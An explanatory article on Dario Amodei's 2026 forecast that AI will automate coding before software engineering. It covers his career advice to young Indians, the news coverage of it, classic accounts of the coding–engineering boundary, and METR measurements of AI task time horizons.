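# Dario Amodei's claim that coding will be automated before software engineering, and his career advice to young people

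## What Amodei was asked and what he answered

Dario Amodei is a co-founder and the chief executive of Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models. In February 2026 he told the Indian investor Nikhil Kamath, on Kamath's podcast *People by WTF*, that AI would take over coding first and the wider work of software engineering later. Kamath asked what a 25-year-old should study in that case. Amodei recommended work that involves other people, work tied to the physical world, building on AI, and critical thinking.

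In the transcript that The Singju Post (2026) published on 24 February, Amodei says he studied physics, took a doctorate in biophysics and became a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford Medical School, expecting to become a professor. He changed course because AI research needed large amounts of computing power, most of which was in industry. He worked at Baidu and Google, led research at OpenAI for several years, and then left with a few colleagues to found Anthropic. The company had 3,500 employees by October 2026, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei is steering a possible $2 trillion IPO*. It sells mainly to other businesses, and one of its products, Claude Code, writes software. Amodei was therefore forecasting the future of a trade that his own company is helping to automate, a subject he knows closely and has a financial interest in.

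Kamath co-founded Zerodha, an Indian stockbroking firm. He told Amodei that he was not a programmer and had recently hired a developer to sit with him for a couple of hours a day and teach him to use AI tools. He described his audience as India's aspiring entrepreneurs, and later as boys and girls of 20 or 25. The two men spoke in Bangalore, where Kamath grew up and watched the IT services industry become a big employer. They probably recorded the conversation in mid-February, since a photograph in *‘It’s going to be painful for a lot of people’* (Munis, 2026) shows Amodei at an Anthropic event in the city on the 16th.

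### Tasks, jobs and agents

Much of the confusion about what Amodei meant comes from mixing up tasks and jobs. A task is one piece of work, such as fixing an error in a program. A job is a bundle of tasks that an employer pays one person to do. Anthropic's *Scenarios for our Economic Future*, an interactive model of the American economy in 2030, treats all jobs this way, using a nurse as its example. AI leaves some of the nurse's tasks unchanged, helps with some, automates others and creates some new ones. So AI can take over even the most visible task in a job without eliminating the job, though the job may also disappear if too little work remains to justify a salary.

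An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps by using tools such as a file editor or a command line (a window for typing instructions to a computer). Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, describes how the company's staff came to rely on agents. Until 2025 they asked chatbots for short pieces of code and copied the output into their files. Coding agents then began to write and edit code on their own, sometimes entire files. By mid-2026 agents could also run the code and delegate hours of work to other agents. Someone has to direct these agents, which is the background to Amodei's mention of managing "teams of AI models" in his answer.

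### Coding first, engineering later

The careers question came well into the conversation, after a long exchange about the future of India's IT companies. Kamath asked several things at once: which industries AI would disrupt and which had some runway left, what book to read, which college to go to, what skill to learn, and what trend would help a new start-up, even if only for a short time.

Amodei began with human-centred tasks, meaning those that involve relating to people. He said code and software engineering were becoming "more and more AI-focused", and he put mathematics and science in the same group. He had not distinguished coding from engineering, so Kamath asked whether he meant coding, which is writing and changing program text, or engineering, where a person works more like an architect. Amodei answered before Kamath had quite finished the question.

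Amodei said that "coding is going away first", then rephrased this in the same sentence as "coding is being done by the AI models first". He said the broader task of software engineering would take longer, but added that "doing that end to end is going to happen as well", a prediction that several news reports later softened or dropped. End to end means that AI does every step, from the first request to working software in use.

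The rephrasing changes the claim. If coding goes away, nobody writes programs any more, but if AI models do the coding, the world may well have more code than before. Amodei settled on the second version, which is also easier to check, since a company can count how much of its code comes from AI. Neither version has a date. The words "first" and "longer" give only an order, so the forecast would hold whether engineering followed coding after one year or after fifteen. He had been more specific in January, when he predicted at Davos, as Fortune (2026) reported, that AI might be six to twelve months from handling most or all of software engineering.

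Having said that AI would do the whole of engineering, Amodei went on to name four things that "may still be present":

- the elements of design;
- making something that is useful to users;
- knowing what the demand is;
- managing teams of AI models.

This list doesn't obviously fit with the sentence before it. An AI that does software engineering from end to end would also do the design, and it would not need a manager. Amodei may have been thinking of the period after AI has taken over coding but before it has taken over the rest. Or he may count knowledge of demand as part of running a business rather than engineering, in which case it could remain useful even after engineering is fully automated.

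The middle period seems the better guess. Amodei then argued that a person who does only 5% of a task can still be very productive while AI does the other 95%, though he conceded that this becomes harder once AI does 99%. Earlier in the conversation he had also called it possible, "maybe even likely", that AI would in the long run be better than most humans at basically everything, including the physical world and the human touch. This suggests that his four areas are places where people will still be useful for a while rather than permanently, though he did not say for how long.

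Amodei's answer was only a few sentences long and should be interpreted cautiously. Kamath introduced the distinction between coding and engineering, and Amodei responded on the spot, correcting himself as he went. His hedges ("I think", "may still be present") seem to reflect real uncertainty, and he may have given no dates simply because Kamath didn't ask for any.

### The rest of the advice

After discussing software, Amodei returned to work that centers on people. He said there was "something to that", and also to work in the physical world, or work that combines the two with analytical skills. His example was the radiologist, who, he said, now spends time talking patients through their scans.

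Kamath asked Amodei to suppose that Kamath was 25, choosing a profession, and wanted "a capitalistic win in the next decade." Which industry should he choose, leaving aside anything with a physical interface? This question about making money within ten years is much narrower than the question of what young people should study. Kamath did not ask about people who want secure work above all, or who are thinking about the thirty years of working life after that decade, and the answer for them might be different.

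He suggested anything that involves building on AI, or working elsewhere in the supply chain. His example was the semiconductor industry, which makes the chips that AI models run on. He liked it because it involves the physical world and calls for "more traditional engineering, not software engineering". Kamath had just asked him to leave out physical work. Amodei may have missed that condition or thought the physical side too valuable to leave out.

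Amodei had explained more of what he meant by building on AI earlier in the conversation, when he discussed the application layer, the products that other companies make on top of a model such as Claude. He said that Anthropic releases a new model every two or three months, and that each release lets people build things that older models were too weak to support. Kamath asked what would stop Anthropic from making a better version of a successful product he had built on Claude and taking the revenue. Amodei replied that a start-up needs a moat, an advantage that rivals cannot easily copy. A little prompting and a user interface around Claude would not count, since anyone could reproduce them. Knowledge of biology or financial regulation might count, because Anthropic has little wish to specialise in either. He would not promise that Anthropic would stay out of its customers' markets, and said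 it had already become a very strong competitor in coding tools.

Start-ups that build on Claude pay Anthropic to use it, and Amodei mentioned in the same part of the discussion that Anthropic's users and revenue in India had doubled since October. He therefore stands to gain if young Indians take this advice, though that doesn't make it bad. He has no such stake in telling them to work with people.

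Last, he recommended basic critical thinking skills, which he said "may be the most important thing to success" in a world where AI can generate anything. He said AI-generated images and videos make it hard to tell what is real, and he wanted young people to have the street smarts not to believe false things or fall for scams. In all his advice, Amodei named one industry, semiconductors, and no college or book, though Kamath had asked about both.

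### How the news reported it

Most people who came across these remarks probably read them in a news report, often a very short one. These reports differ from the transcript in ways that matter to someone choosing a career.

NDTV, the Indian broadcaster, published an article on 24 February, the same day as the transcript. It wrote that software engineering "will be done by AI models" and continued directly into Amodei's list of design, usefulness, demand and managing AI teams. The transcript separates the two with a full stop and the word "But". Without that break, the four things that might remain for people read as things that AI will do, which is close to the opposite of what he meant. The article also weakened his forecast that AI would do software engineering from end to end. It said he expected that engineering "will also be affected", which almost any change in the trade would make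 true.

NDTV published a second article the next day. It reported that coding would be automated first and that comprehensive software engineering would take longer, but it left out the end-to-end clause, so a student could easily conclude that engineering was the safe choice. It also said that the focus "should be on design, user demand, and system-level thinking", which turned Amodei's guess about what might be left into a recommendation. The article had added system-level thinking to his list and dropped managing teams of AI models. To its credit, it quoted Kamath's question about a capitalistic win, so readers could see what sort of success the two men were discussing.

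The fullest February account is *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's career advice for young Indians* (2026), which a blog reposted on 25 February with a credit to the business site Moneycontrol. It quotes the end-to-end clause and all four of the remaining tasks. Its commentary overstates his claim by describing the four as "likely to remain human-driven for longer", when Amodei had said only that they may still be present. A sub-heading calls the mix of human, physical and analytical skills "The Safe Bet", which is hard to reconcile with his view that AI may in time surpass most people at those things too. Like both NDTV articles, it omits his remark about mathematics and science. That is a serious gap in a report on what to study, because readers put off computing by the forecast might well turn to those subjects.

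Shorter news items cut more of his answer. Inshorts' *Anthropic CEO shares career advice for Indian students*, a brief of a few lines, reduced the forecast to "coding is going away". It dropped the word "first", which removed the order of events, and did not mention what happens to engineering. The Mainstream's *Anthropic CEO highlights future career paths for students* (2026) kept the second step, but wrote that AI would take over coding tasks before "replacing broader software engineering roles". Amodei had spoken of the broader *task* of software engineering, and he did not settle in this answer whether automating tasks would eliminate jobs. NE Herald's *As AI takes over tech* (2026), which took its quotations from other media, said that coding might be fully automated in future, whereas Amodei had said that AI models were already doing it.

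The remarks recirculated on 11 July 2026, four and a half months after the podcast, when at least three Indian outlets carried them within hours of one another. India Blooms' *'Coding is going away first'* (2026) presented them as a "stark AI warning". Its summary keeps both steps of the forecast, that AI will automate coding before taking over broader engineering tasks, but it uses the present tense (Amodei "says") and gives no date for the remarks. The page's keywords include the Kamath podcast, which identifies the source, but readers do not normally see keywords.

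So does the Malayalam-language newspaper Madhyamam (2026), whose headline means "First coding will disappear, then software engineering too". The article reports his old remark under a San Francisco dateline, although Amodei had been speaking in Bangalore, and begins the quotation with "soon", a word that is not in the transcript. Sakshi's Telugu article *సాఫ్ట్‌వేర్ ఉద్యోగాలు కనుమరుగవుతాయ్!* (2026) went further, with a headline that means "Software jobs will disappear!". Its English summary is milder and closer to the source: AI will automate most coding, reshape software jobs and make critical thinking more important.

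Without the date, anyone who took the July articles for news would have thought that Amodei was describing the state of AI that summer rather than the previous winter. His company releases a new model every two or three months, so the gap amounts to one or two generations of models. The missing date also shifts the starting point for judging whether he was right.

Hindustan Times' *Nikhil Kamath advises 17-year-olds to build on emerging AI technologies* (2026), published on 28 October, reports career advice from Kamath himself. He says young people have an advantage over earlier generations because they can find learning resources online and use AI to understand any subject. The article does not repeat the earlier podcast coverage, but its headline quotes him as saying "I would build on the application layer". Amodei had urged Indian entrepreneurs to do the same in February, when Kamath asked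 him what would stop Anthropic from taking the business away.

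## Where coding ends and software engineering begins

Coding is better understood as part of software engineering than as a separate activity. Coding is writing and changing program text so that it does what someone has already decided it should do. Software engineering is the whole work of deciding what software to build, designing it, coding it, checking it, running it and maintaining it. In his question to Amodei, Kamath proposed treating coding and engineering as "two completely different things". Amodei seems to have seen coding as part of engineering, since he calls software engineering "the broader task" in The Singju Post's transcript.

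Some of his forecast is true by definition, because coding is part of software engineering and AI cannot do the whole before it does the part. The forecast could still fail in other ways. Another part of the work, such as testing, might have been automated before coding. The rest might be automated so soon after coding that the order hardly matters to anyone choosing a career, or it might never be fully automated. Much depends on how large the rest is and how different it is from coding, which programmers were already arguing about in the 1980s.

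### Older ways of drawing the line

The best-known division comes from Fred Brooks, a computer scientist at the University of North Carolina. In *No Silver Bullet*, Brooks (1986) wrote that "the hard thing about building software is deciding what to say, not saying it." He called the difficulties of deciding "essential" and those of saying it "accidental". Both terms come from Aristotle, and "accidental" here means incidental. The essential work is deciding what information the program keeps, how its pieces relate, and what should happen in each case. The accidental work is expressing those decisions in a programming language and making the program run on a real machine.

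Brooks backed this up with arithmetic. If accidental work takes up a share *a* of all effort, removing all of it multiplies output by 1/(1 − *a*). A tenfold gain therefore requires *a* to be at least nine-tenths, and he doubted that it was. By the same arithmetic, if AI wrote all the code instantly, a team that had spent half its time coding would double its output, while a team that had spent a fifth of its time coding would increase its output by only a quarter.

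On Brooks's account, machines could take over all of the accidental work, and by 1986 they had already taken over much of it. He reported that most observers credited high-level programming languages with making programmers at least five times as productive. He expected little from artificial intelligence, but he was thinking mainly of expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. His division shows where the difficulty lies, but it doesn't prove that no machine could ever handle it. He also gave a reason to think that faster coding would help with the essential work. He argued that clients cannot say exactly what they want until they have tried some versions, so developers should build quick prototypes. If AI lets developers build prototypes with almost no effort, clients can decide what they want sooner, and the gain may be larger than the arithmetic suggests.

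In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur argued that programmers' main product is their own understanding of the program, which he called a theory, and that the program text and documentation are secondary. He borrowed this sense of "theory" from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, for whom it meant the knowledge that lets people do a thing and also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. Naur used "programming" for the whole of design and implementation, so his word is closer to software engineering than to coding.

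One of his two main examples concerns a compiler, a program that translates the code people write into instructions a computer can run. One team had built a good compiler, and a second team wanted to extend it to a slightly larger language. The second team had the annotated program text, extensive written design discussion, and personal advice from the first team. Even so, it proposed several patches that ignored what the existing structure could already do and would have wrecked its simplicity. The first team spotted these problems instantly and suggested simple alternatives. Other programmers later took over the new compiler without the first team's advice. After about ten years the original structure was still visible, but their additions had made it useless.

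Naur concluded that a program dies when the team that holds its theory breaks up, even if the program still runs, and that nobody can recover the theory from documents alone. If Naur is right, a machine could take over writing the code while the understanding stayed with people. The claim that understanding would stay with people is the weakest step. He argued that no set of rules could capture a programmer's sense of which new demand resembles which old one, but today's AI models learn from examples and don't need anyone to write those rules down. His argument doesn't rule out a model having a theory of a program if it can explain the program, justify its parts and change it well. The compiler story is only one case, but it is still a useful warning, because an AI agent that joins an old project with only the files is in the second team's position without the advice that team received.

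In *Software Engineering at Google* (2020), Titus Winters, Tom Manshreck and Hyrum Wright call software engineering "programming integrated over time", and add that it involves more people and harder trade-offs than programming does. A script that someone runs once and deletes is only a programming problem, while a program that has to last for decades must keep working through changes in hardware, security threats and ownership. They estimate that reasonable life spans for code differ by a factor of about 100,000.

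Popular programs are especially hard to change because, given enough users, everything a program observably does will have somebody depending on it, including things its makers never promised. The book calls this Hyrum's Law. Its example is a collection whose items happen to come out in a certain order. If other programmers start relying on that order, an improvement that changes it breaks their programs.

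If the difference depends on how long a program lasts, a machine could do some small jobs entirely, including the deciding and the checking, long before it could maintain an old system with many users. Someone who asks AI for a script to rename holiday photos, and finds that it works, has seen AI do an entire easy job. The book points out that beginners' programs usually last hours or days, so students get most of their practice on the kind of program a machine could take over first.

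### What the official job descriptions say

US government statistics separate people who mostly code from people who do the wider work of software engineering. *Computer Programmers*, an entry in the US occupational database O*NET, says that programmers "create, modify, and test the code" and work from specifications that developers or others draw up. This is very close to coding as defined above. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Computer Programmers* (2025) similarly says that they turn developers' designs into instructions a computer can follow.

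Developers have many more duties. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers* (2025), they analyse what users need, design each piece of a system, plan how the pieces will fit together, and keep the program working after its release. The Bureau says that writing code "is not their primary responsibility". It counted about 1.7 million developers and about 121,000 programmers in the United States in 2024, so few people there have coding alone as their official occupation.

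The boundary is blurry in practice. Some developers write the code themselves instead of instructing a programmer, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics notes that some programmers take on design. The descriptions also omit how many hours go to each duty. If two developers with the same job title work eight-hour days, and one writes code for four hours and the other for one, AI that did all their coding would free half of the first developer's day and an eighth of the second's. A job title is therefore a poor guide to how much of the job AI coding would remove.

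### Adding refunds to a shop

Suppose an online clothes shop wants customers to be able to claim a refund without telephoning. The work might go like this:

| Step | What people do | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The support team explains the problem, and the shop decides whether to build a refund page or buy one | Engineering |
| Rules | Someone settles how long customers have, who pays the postage and what happens to discounts | Engineering |
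| Design | An engineer plans how refunds connect to orders, stock and the payment company | Engineering |
| Writing | A programmer writes the page and the instructions that send the money | Coding |
| Tests | Someone writes small programs that check the refund code | Disputed |
| Review | A colleague reads the new code before it joins the shop's main program | Disputed |
| Release | The team switches refunds on for a few customers and watches for trouble | Engineering |
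| Debugging | A customer receives the money twice, and someone finds out why | Disputed |
| Maintenance | The payment company changes its system, and the shop has to adapt | Engineering, with some coding |

Only one of the nine steps is plainly coding, though it could easily take longer than several of the others together. Somebody also has to make the rules exact, even if they may look like a job for the shop's managers rather than its engineers. Much of the detail comes from outside, since consumer law, the card companies and the shop's accountant all have requirements, and these may not fit together well. Brooks called this conformity, and counted it among the essential difficulties because redesigning the software alone can't remove it.

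Even writing the code involves decisions. Halfway through, the programmer may notice that nobody has said whether the refund for a gift goes to the person who bought it or the person who received it. A careful programmer would ask, but one in a hurry picks an answer and so makes a small engineering decision while apparently just coding.

### Where the line gives way

Debugging, or finding and removing the cause of a fault, can be either coding or software engineering. The customer who received the money twice may have done so because a misplaced line ran the payment step again. Fixing that is coding, because everyone already knew what the program should do. Or the payment company may have been slow to reply, and the shop's program tried again after the first payment had gone through. If nobody had decided how the program should handle slow replies, someone has to decide now, and the repair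 is design work. The team learns which kind of fault it has only after finding the cause, so it can't set aside the coding faults for AI in advance.

Naur's other main example suggests that finding the cause of a fault may itself depend on knowing the whole system. A company sold a factory-monitoring program of about 200,000 lines. The company's fault-finders had worked on the system for years, since the design stage, and relied almost entirely on what they knew and on the annotated program text. Other programmers, who ran particular installations and had full documentation, regularly got stuck on problems the fault-finders could easily solve.

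Code review also mixes the two. Checking that the refund page follows the agreed rules is close to coding, while asking whether the change fits the rest of the program is engineering, and is what Naur's first team did for the second. Some teams have now stopped reading code altogether. In *Highlights from my conversation about agentic engineering on Lenny's Podcast* (2026), Willison says that he no longer types about 95% of the code he produces, and he describes an experiment at the company StrongDM, where the policy is that nobody types or reads code. Unless the staff can gain a theory of the program in some other way, they may end up running a program that no person understands by Naur's standard.

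Willison also says the bottleneck has moved to testing. A test is a short program that runs another program and checks the result, for example that the shop accepts a refund claim on day 30 and refuses it on day 31. Writing the test is coding, but it takes engineering to know that day 31 is too late and that the boundary is worth checking. The difference matters when AI writes both the program and its tests, because if it misunderstands the refund rule, it may build the same mistake into both, and every test will pass.

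The line between coding and software engineering is hardest to draw when a specification, a written statement of what a program should do, is exact enough to leave nothing to decide. Such a specification is itself a program. Brooks quotes the computer scientist David Parnas, who said that "automatic programming" had always been a euphemism for programming in a higher-level language than people had at the time. Someone who wrote out every refund rule, exception and order of events precisely enough for a machine to follow without judgement would still be coding, even if they wrote in English.

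AI models have changed this, because people can give them vague instructions. If told to "let customers claim refunds", a coding agent will produce something that works, and will choose for itself whether the money goes back to the card or becomes shop credit. That choice is part of the engineering. So an arrangement in which AI does all the coding and people make all the decisions probably won't last. Either people spell out every detail, which is a kind of coding, or they leave gaps and the AI decides how to fill them. As people come to trust AI to fill larger gaps, it takes over more of the engineering.

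### Amodei's own scale

Amodei gave a more careful account of these stages in another interview that February, with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. In the transcript, Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026), presses him on his remark that AI was "almost there for software engineering". By what measure, Patel asked, given that compilers already write all the lines that computers actually run? Amodei agreed that counting lines was a poor measure and said that people had repeatedly misunderstood his predictions. He then set out a scale:

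1. AI writes 90% of the lines of code.
2. AI writes 100% of them.
3. AI does 90% of software engineering tasks end to end, including setting up computer systems, testing features and writing memos.
4. AI does 100% of today's software engineering tasks.
5. Demand for software engineers falls by 90%.

Amodei said he had predicted eight or nine months earlier that AI would reach the first stage within three to six months. It had done so at Anthropic and many of its customers, but he called this "a very weak criterion". People had taken him to mean that the world would no longer need 90% of its software engineers, and he told Patel that the two claims were "worlds apart".

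The first two stages of the scale are measured in lines of code, the next two in tasks, and the last in demand for workers. Reaching one stage is therefore weak evidence about a stage measured in a different unit. A team could have AI write every line and still spend most of its week on refund rules and meetings with the payment company. The step from the fourth stage to the fifth also depends on how much more software people would buy if it became cheap, which has little to do with what AI can do.

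The word "today's" in the fourth stage leaves room for jobs to survive. Amodei said that engineers would not necessarily be out of work even then, because they could manage and take on new, higher-level tasks. But he also said he expects the fifth stage to arrive. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, a commentary on the interview, agrees with him that going from 90% to 100% of code greatly increases productivity, but is more doubtful about the fall in demand, which it says would take "quite a lot of improved productivity".

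The interview also helps explain why Amodei told Kamath that knowing what is in demand might remain a job for people. Patel had suggested that a software engineer's job might include writing long memos about a grand vision, as Amodei's own job does. Amodei replied that this was the company's job and not the engineer's, although he counted design documents as engineering. He seems to define engineering more narrowly than the definition at the start of this section does, and to leave out some of the decision-making. This makes it more likely that he regarded knowledge of demand as part of running a business, but it doesn't explain why he also listed design among the things that might remain for people.

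Amodei used the word "coding" more loosely when he gave dates. He told Patel that with coding "we'll be there in one or two years", and that AI would certainly be capable of "end-to-end coding" within ten. "End-to-end coding" hardly makes sense if coding means writing program text to order, so he probably meant something nearer to the third or fourth stage. If so, he gave Patel a rough date for the part of the forecast that he left undated with Kamath.

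### From lines of code to lost jobs

Critics have accused Amodei of moving from claims about one end of this scale to claims about the other. Turkovic (2026), an engineer who has built and run software for more than twenty years, responded to the forecast Amodei made at Davos in January. Amodei's evidence was that engineers at Anthropic had stopped writing code and only edited what the model wrote. Turkovic accepted this but said it showed that one part of the job had been automated, turning settled decisions into code, which "was never the hard part". The engineers still chose the architecture, specified what the program should do, and caught output that looked right but was subtly wrong. They also worked at a company that builds the tools, so their experience is a poor guide to what would happen at a bank with a fifteen-year-old program and inadequate documentation.

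This is a good objection to the Davos argument, because evidence about lines of code cannot by itself support a forecast about nearly all engineering tasks. Turkovic is less convincing when he says that AI *cannot* make the other decisions because they require context held within the organisation. Some of that context is written down, and Patel pointed out to Amodei that an AI can read all of a company's messages and files in minutes. Unwritten context is a better example of what AI lacks, since Naur's second team also had documents and they were not enough.

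In *AI to replace programmers?*, the cognitive scientist Herbert Roitblat makes a broader attack on the earlier forecast that AI would write 90% and then all of the code. He says the forecast rests on several faulty assumptions, including that the last 10% of the code is as easy as the first and that developers only copy and paste code. Like Patel, he observes that compilers have produced most of the code that computers run since at least the 1970s, without putting programmers out of work. He lists 19 activities that O*NET gives for software developers. Most involve analysing needs, consulting people, planning or supervising, and only about three involve making or changing software directly. Some are odd, such as recommending equipment to control dust and humidity, so the list is not a reliable record of how developers spend their days.

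Roitblat's objection to treating code as the whole job holds up better than his doubts about what AI could write. He cited models that scored under 5% on the 2025 US mathematical olympiad, but later models have scored far higher. He also expected models to fail completely on code unlike anything they had seen. His comparison with compilers is limited too, because a coding agent given a vague request has to make decisions, such as those about refunds, that a compiler doesn't make.

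News headlines have conflated coding with software engineering more plainly than Amodei did. In February, the headline on an article by Munis said that software engineers "could go extinct this year" and attributed the claim to the creator of Claude Code. The article's opening makes the milder claim that the job *title* could be gone by the end of the year, which could happen even if the people who held it kept working under another title.

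Amodei's forecast in his answer to Kamath covers the second stage of his scale and goes on to the fourth. He did not offer the automation of coding as proof that engineering would follow, and he gave no other reason to expect it. He also did not say that engineers would lose their jobs.

But Kamath had asked on behalf of people choosing a career, who most need to know about the fifth stage, the demand for engineers. Amodei answered with a forecast about tasks and left listeners to work out what it meant for jobs. He told Patel that he expects far fewer engineering jobs, but he did not say so in his answer to Kamath.

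## Why coding comes first, and how far the rest has followed

Amodei told Kamath that coding would be automated before software engineering, but he didn't explain why. The reason is mostly how companies train AI models. Models improve fastest at tasks that have many examples to learn from and results that a computer can check immediately. Writing code has both, while deciding what to build and keeping it running for years have much less of either.

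### Why code was easy to learn

Programmers have published a vast amount of code on sites such as GitHub, usually with a record of every change and often with the discussion behind it. AI companies start by training a model to predict the next piece of text in this material, which teaches it programming languages and the usual solutions to common problems. Grady Booch, IBM's chief scientist for software engineering, says in *The third golden age of software engineering*, an early 2026 interview with The Pragmatic Engineer, that tools such as Claude have mostly learned from problems that programmers have solved over and over. He says this makes them very good at ordinary web applications, but that computing includes much more.

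Imitation has limits, since public code is full of mistakes. To get further, AI companies use reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. For the clothes shop's refund page, it would go roughly like this:

1. The trainers give the model a written task, such as accepting refund claims for 30 days, and prepare tests that it cannot see.
2. The model writes many different versions of the program.
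3. A computer runs the tests on each version. One test makes a claim on day 30, and another makes a claim on day 31.
4. Versions that pass earn a reward, and the training program adjusts the model so that it produces similar work more often.
5. The trainers move on to another task and repeat the process.

Nobody has to read the code, so trainers can run a huge number of attempts. This helps most with hard problems. If a model succeeds with probability *p* on each try, its chance of at least one success in *n* independent tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a task it solves 1% of the time, 100 tries give a 63% chance of at least one success to reward, and 500 tries give more than 99%.

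According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), reinforcement learning has driven the gains in coding and mathematics because computers can check the answers in both fields. The research group Epoch AI found that several measures of AI ability began to rise faster at about the time the first reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem before answering, appeared in 2024. Its *Have AI capabilities accelerated* cautions that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks whose results are harder to verify.

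Being able to check code easily also helps once a model is in use. Willison recalls that people used to have to run a chatbot's code themselves to see whether it worked, but now a coding agent runs it for them and can try again if the code fails. He says it is much harder to tell whether AI has done a good job on an essay or a lawsuit.

Coding also came first partly because AI companies had their own reasons to put effort into it. At Davos in January 2026, as quoted in Windows Central's *Engineers don’t write code anymore*, Amodei described a plan to make models that were good at coding and AI research, then use them to build the next models faster. The companies might have made more progress in other kinds of work if they had tried as hard there, and they may well turn to that work now that coding is largely done.

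### Slower and vaguer feedback

Suppose a model proposes two designs for the shop's refunds. One stores each refund with the original order, and the other stores refunds separately. Either would pass every test on the day the page opens. Eighteen months later the payment company changes its system, and the shop's engineers need a month to adapt the design they chose. They still don't know whether they chose badly, because nobody built the other design.

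A trainer would struggle to reward good design in the same way. One computer can run a one-minute test 1,440 times a day, but finding out how well a design holds up over five years takes five years. By then, Anthropic would have released another 20 or 30 models if it kept releasing one every two or three months. The result would also be hard to interpret, since a design that held up badly might have been poor, or the only engineer who understood it might have left.

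Demand is sometimes easier to measure. A large website can show a new refund page to half its customers and compare the two groups within weeks. But a start-up with no customers can't do this, and nobody can use such a test to decide whether to found a company. If sales rise after a launch, the cause may be the product, the season or a competitor's mistake.

Some of the feedback is vague as well as slow. Two experienced engineers may disagree about whether a design is too complicated, even after years of working with it, so it is hard to give the design the score that reinforcement learning requires. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, made a similar argument in January, saying that progress is slower in messy real-world fields because people cannot verify results quickly.

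### Whether the gap only delays automation

Amodei thinks AI will eventually take over even the small parts of programming that it was still bad at in March 2025. Speaking that month at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, he predicted that "eventually all those little islands will get picked off by AI systems" (quoted in Fore, 2025, *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming*).

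This is plausible, because trainers can replace some slow judgements with quick ones. They can ask experienced engineers to grade designs, then train a second model to imitate the grades. They could also use the long histories of public code. A model would design a program, a computer would test it against ten changes that the real project later needed, and the score would depend on how many caused trouble. This would take an afternoon instead of years of maintenance. Skill at checkable work may also carry over to work that is harder to check, as it often does for people who have spent years fixing bugs in other people's code.

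Grading is the weak point, because a model trained on engineers' grades learns what those engineers like, including their mistakes about what will last. Testing a design against old changes only covers demands that past projects happened to face. Hassabis said it was unknown whether AI could take over the whole cycle of improving itself, and that some fields might first need artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at all kinds of tasks.

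Forecasters have tended to underestimate the speed of AI progress, at least where results can be checked. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's ability by its time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, based on how long a human expert would need. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the longest horizon on software tasks would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. By 5 March METR had estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, a very rough figure with a range of 5 to 66 hours, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called her software forecasts much too conservative. Her mistake is a good reason not to expect slow progress in coding, but it is weaker evidence about design or demand, which those tasks hardly measured.

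### How much code AI writes

Anthropic disclosed in a filing for its stock market listing that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its codebase in September 2026, as the Chinese financial site 金融界 reported in *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026). In June, the company had put Claude's share of new production code at more than 80%, according to *80% Code Used In Claude Is Written By Claude, Claims Anthopic* (Ghosh, 2026).

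Like any count of code, these figures leave out the time people spent deciding and checking. They also cover only new contributions, so they don't show who could safely change existing code.

In an interview with Casey Newton, Platformer's *Claude Code's creator on the end of the software engineer*, Boris Cherny of Anthropic says that people have quoted him out of context as saying that coding is "solved". He meant only his own coding, on fairly new and simple programs. Claude had by then written all of Claude Code for more than six months. But he said the model still made mistakes in the huge, complicated codebases of customers such as NASA.

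Anthropic is also unusual because its engineers know the tool better than almost anyone, and because AI companies can spend far more on agents than an ordinary employer could justify. Some AI researchers use up to $23,000 worth of computing a day on coding agents, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), an article about OpenAI.

Figures from other companies are incomplete and often old. Google's chief executive put AI's share of new code at more than 25% in early 2025, and Windows Central reported 30% for Microsoft in January 2026. Cherny said he asked a couple of hundred founders at Y Combinator, an American programme for start-ups, whether Claude Code wrote all their code. About half raised their hands, and only one person said that AI wrote none of it. But these start-ups usually have only a few employees and almost no old code, so, like Anthropic, they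 are not typical of the industry.

### How much of the wider work AI does

METR's time horizons cover more than coding, because a task that takes an expert several days usually involves planning and some design. METR first estimates how long each task would take a human expert. It then has the AI attempt the tasks and, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, fits a curve to the results. In simplified form the curve is

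*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵇ),

where *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the time a person would need, *h* is the time horizon, and *b* is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. An employer would usually want better odds than that. If *b* were 1, the model would succeed 80% of the time only on tasks a quarter as long as its horizon.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported for METR that by November 2026 the best public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025 the longest horizon had been about an hour. Horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, gives a more generous figure of about a working week,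 taken from another news outlet.

The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than any single horizon. METR mostly estimates how long its longer tasks take humans. In its January update, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a blogger's reanalysis of the data (ErnestScribbler, 2026), found that uncertainty about human times changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but that a plausible systematic error could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With an error that large, a horizon reported as 27 hours could be as short as 12 hours or as long as 62.

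The doublings also don't all represent equal progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) examined 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

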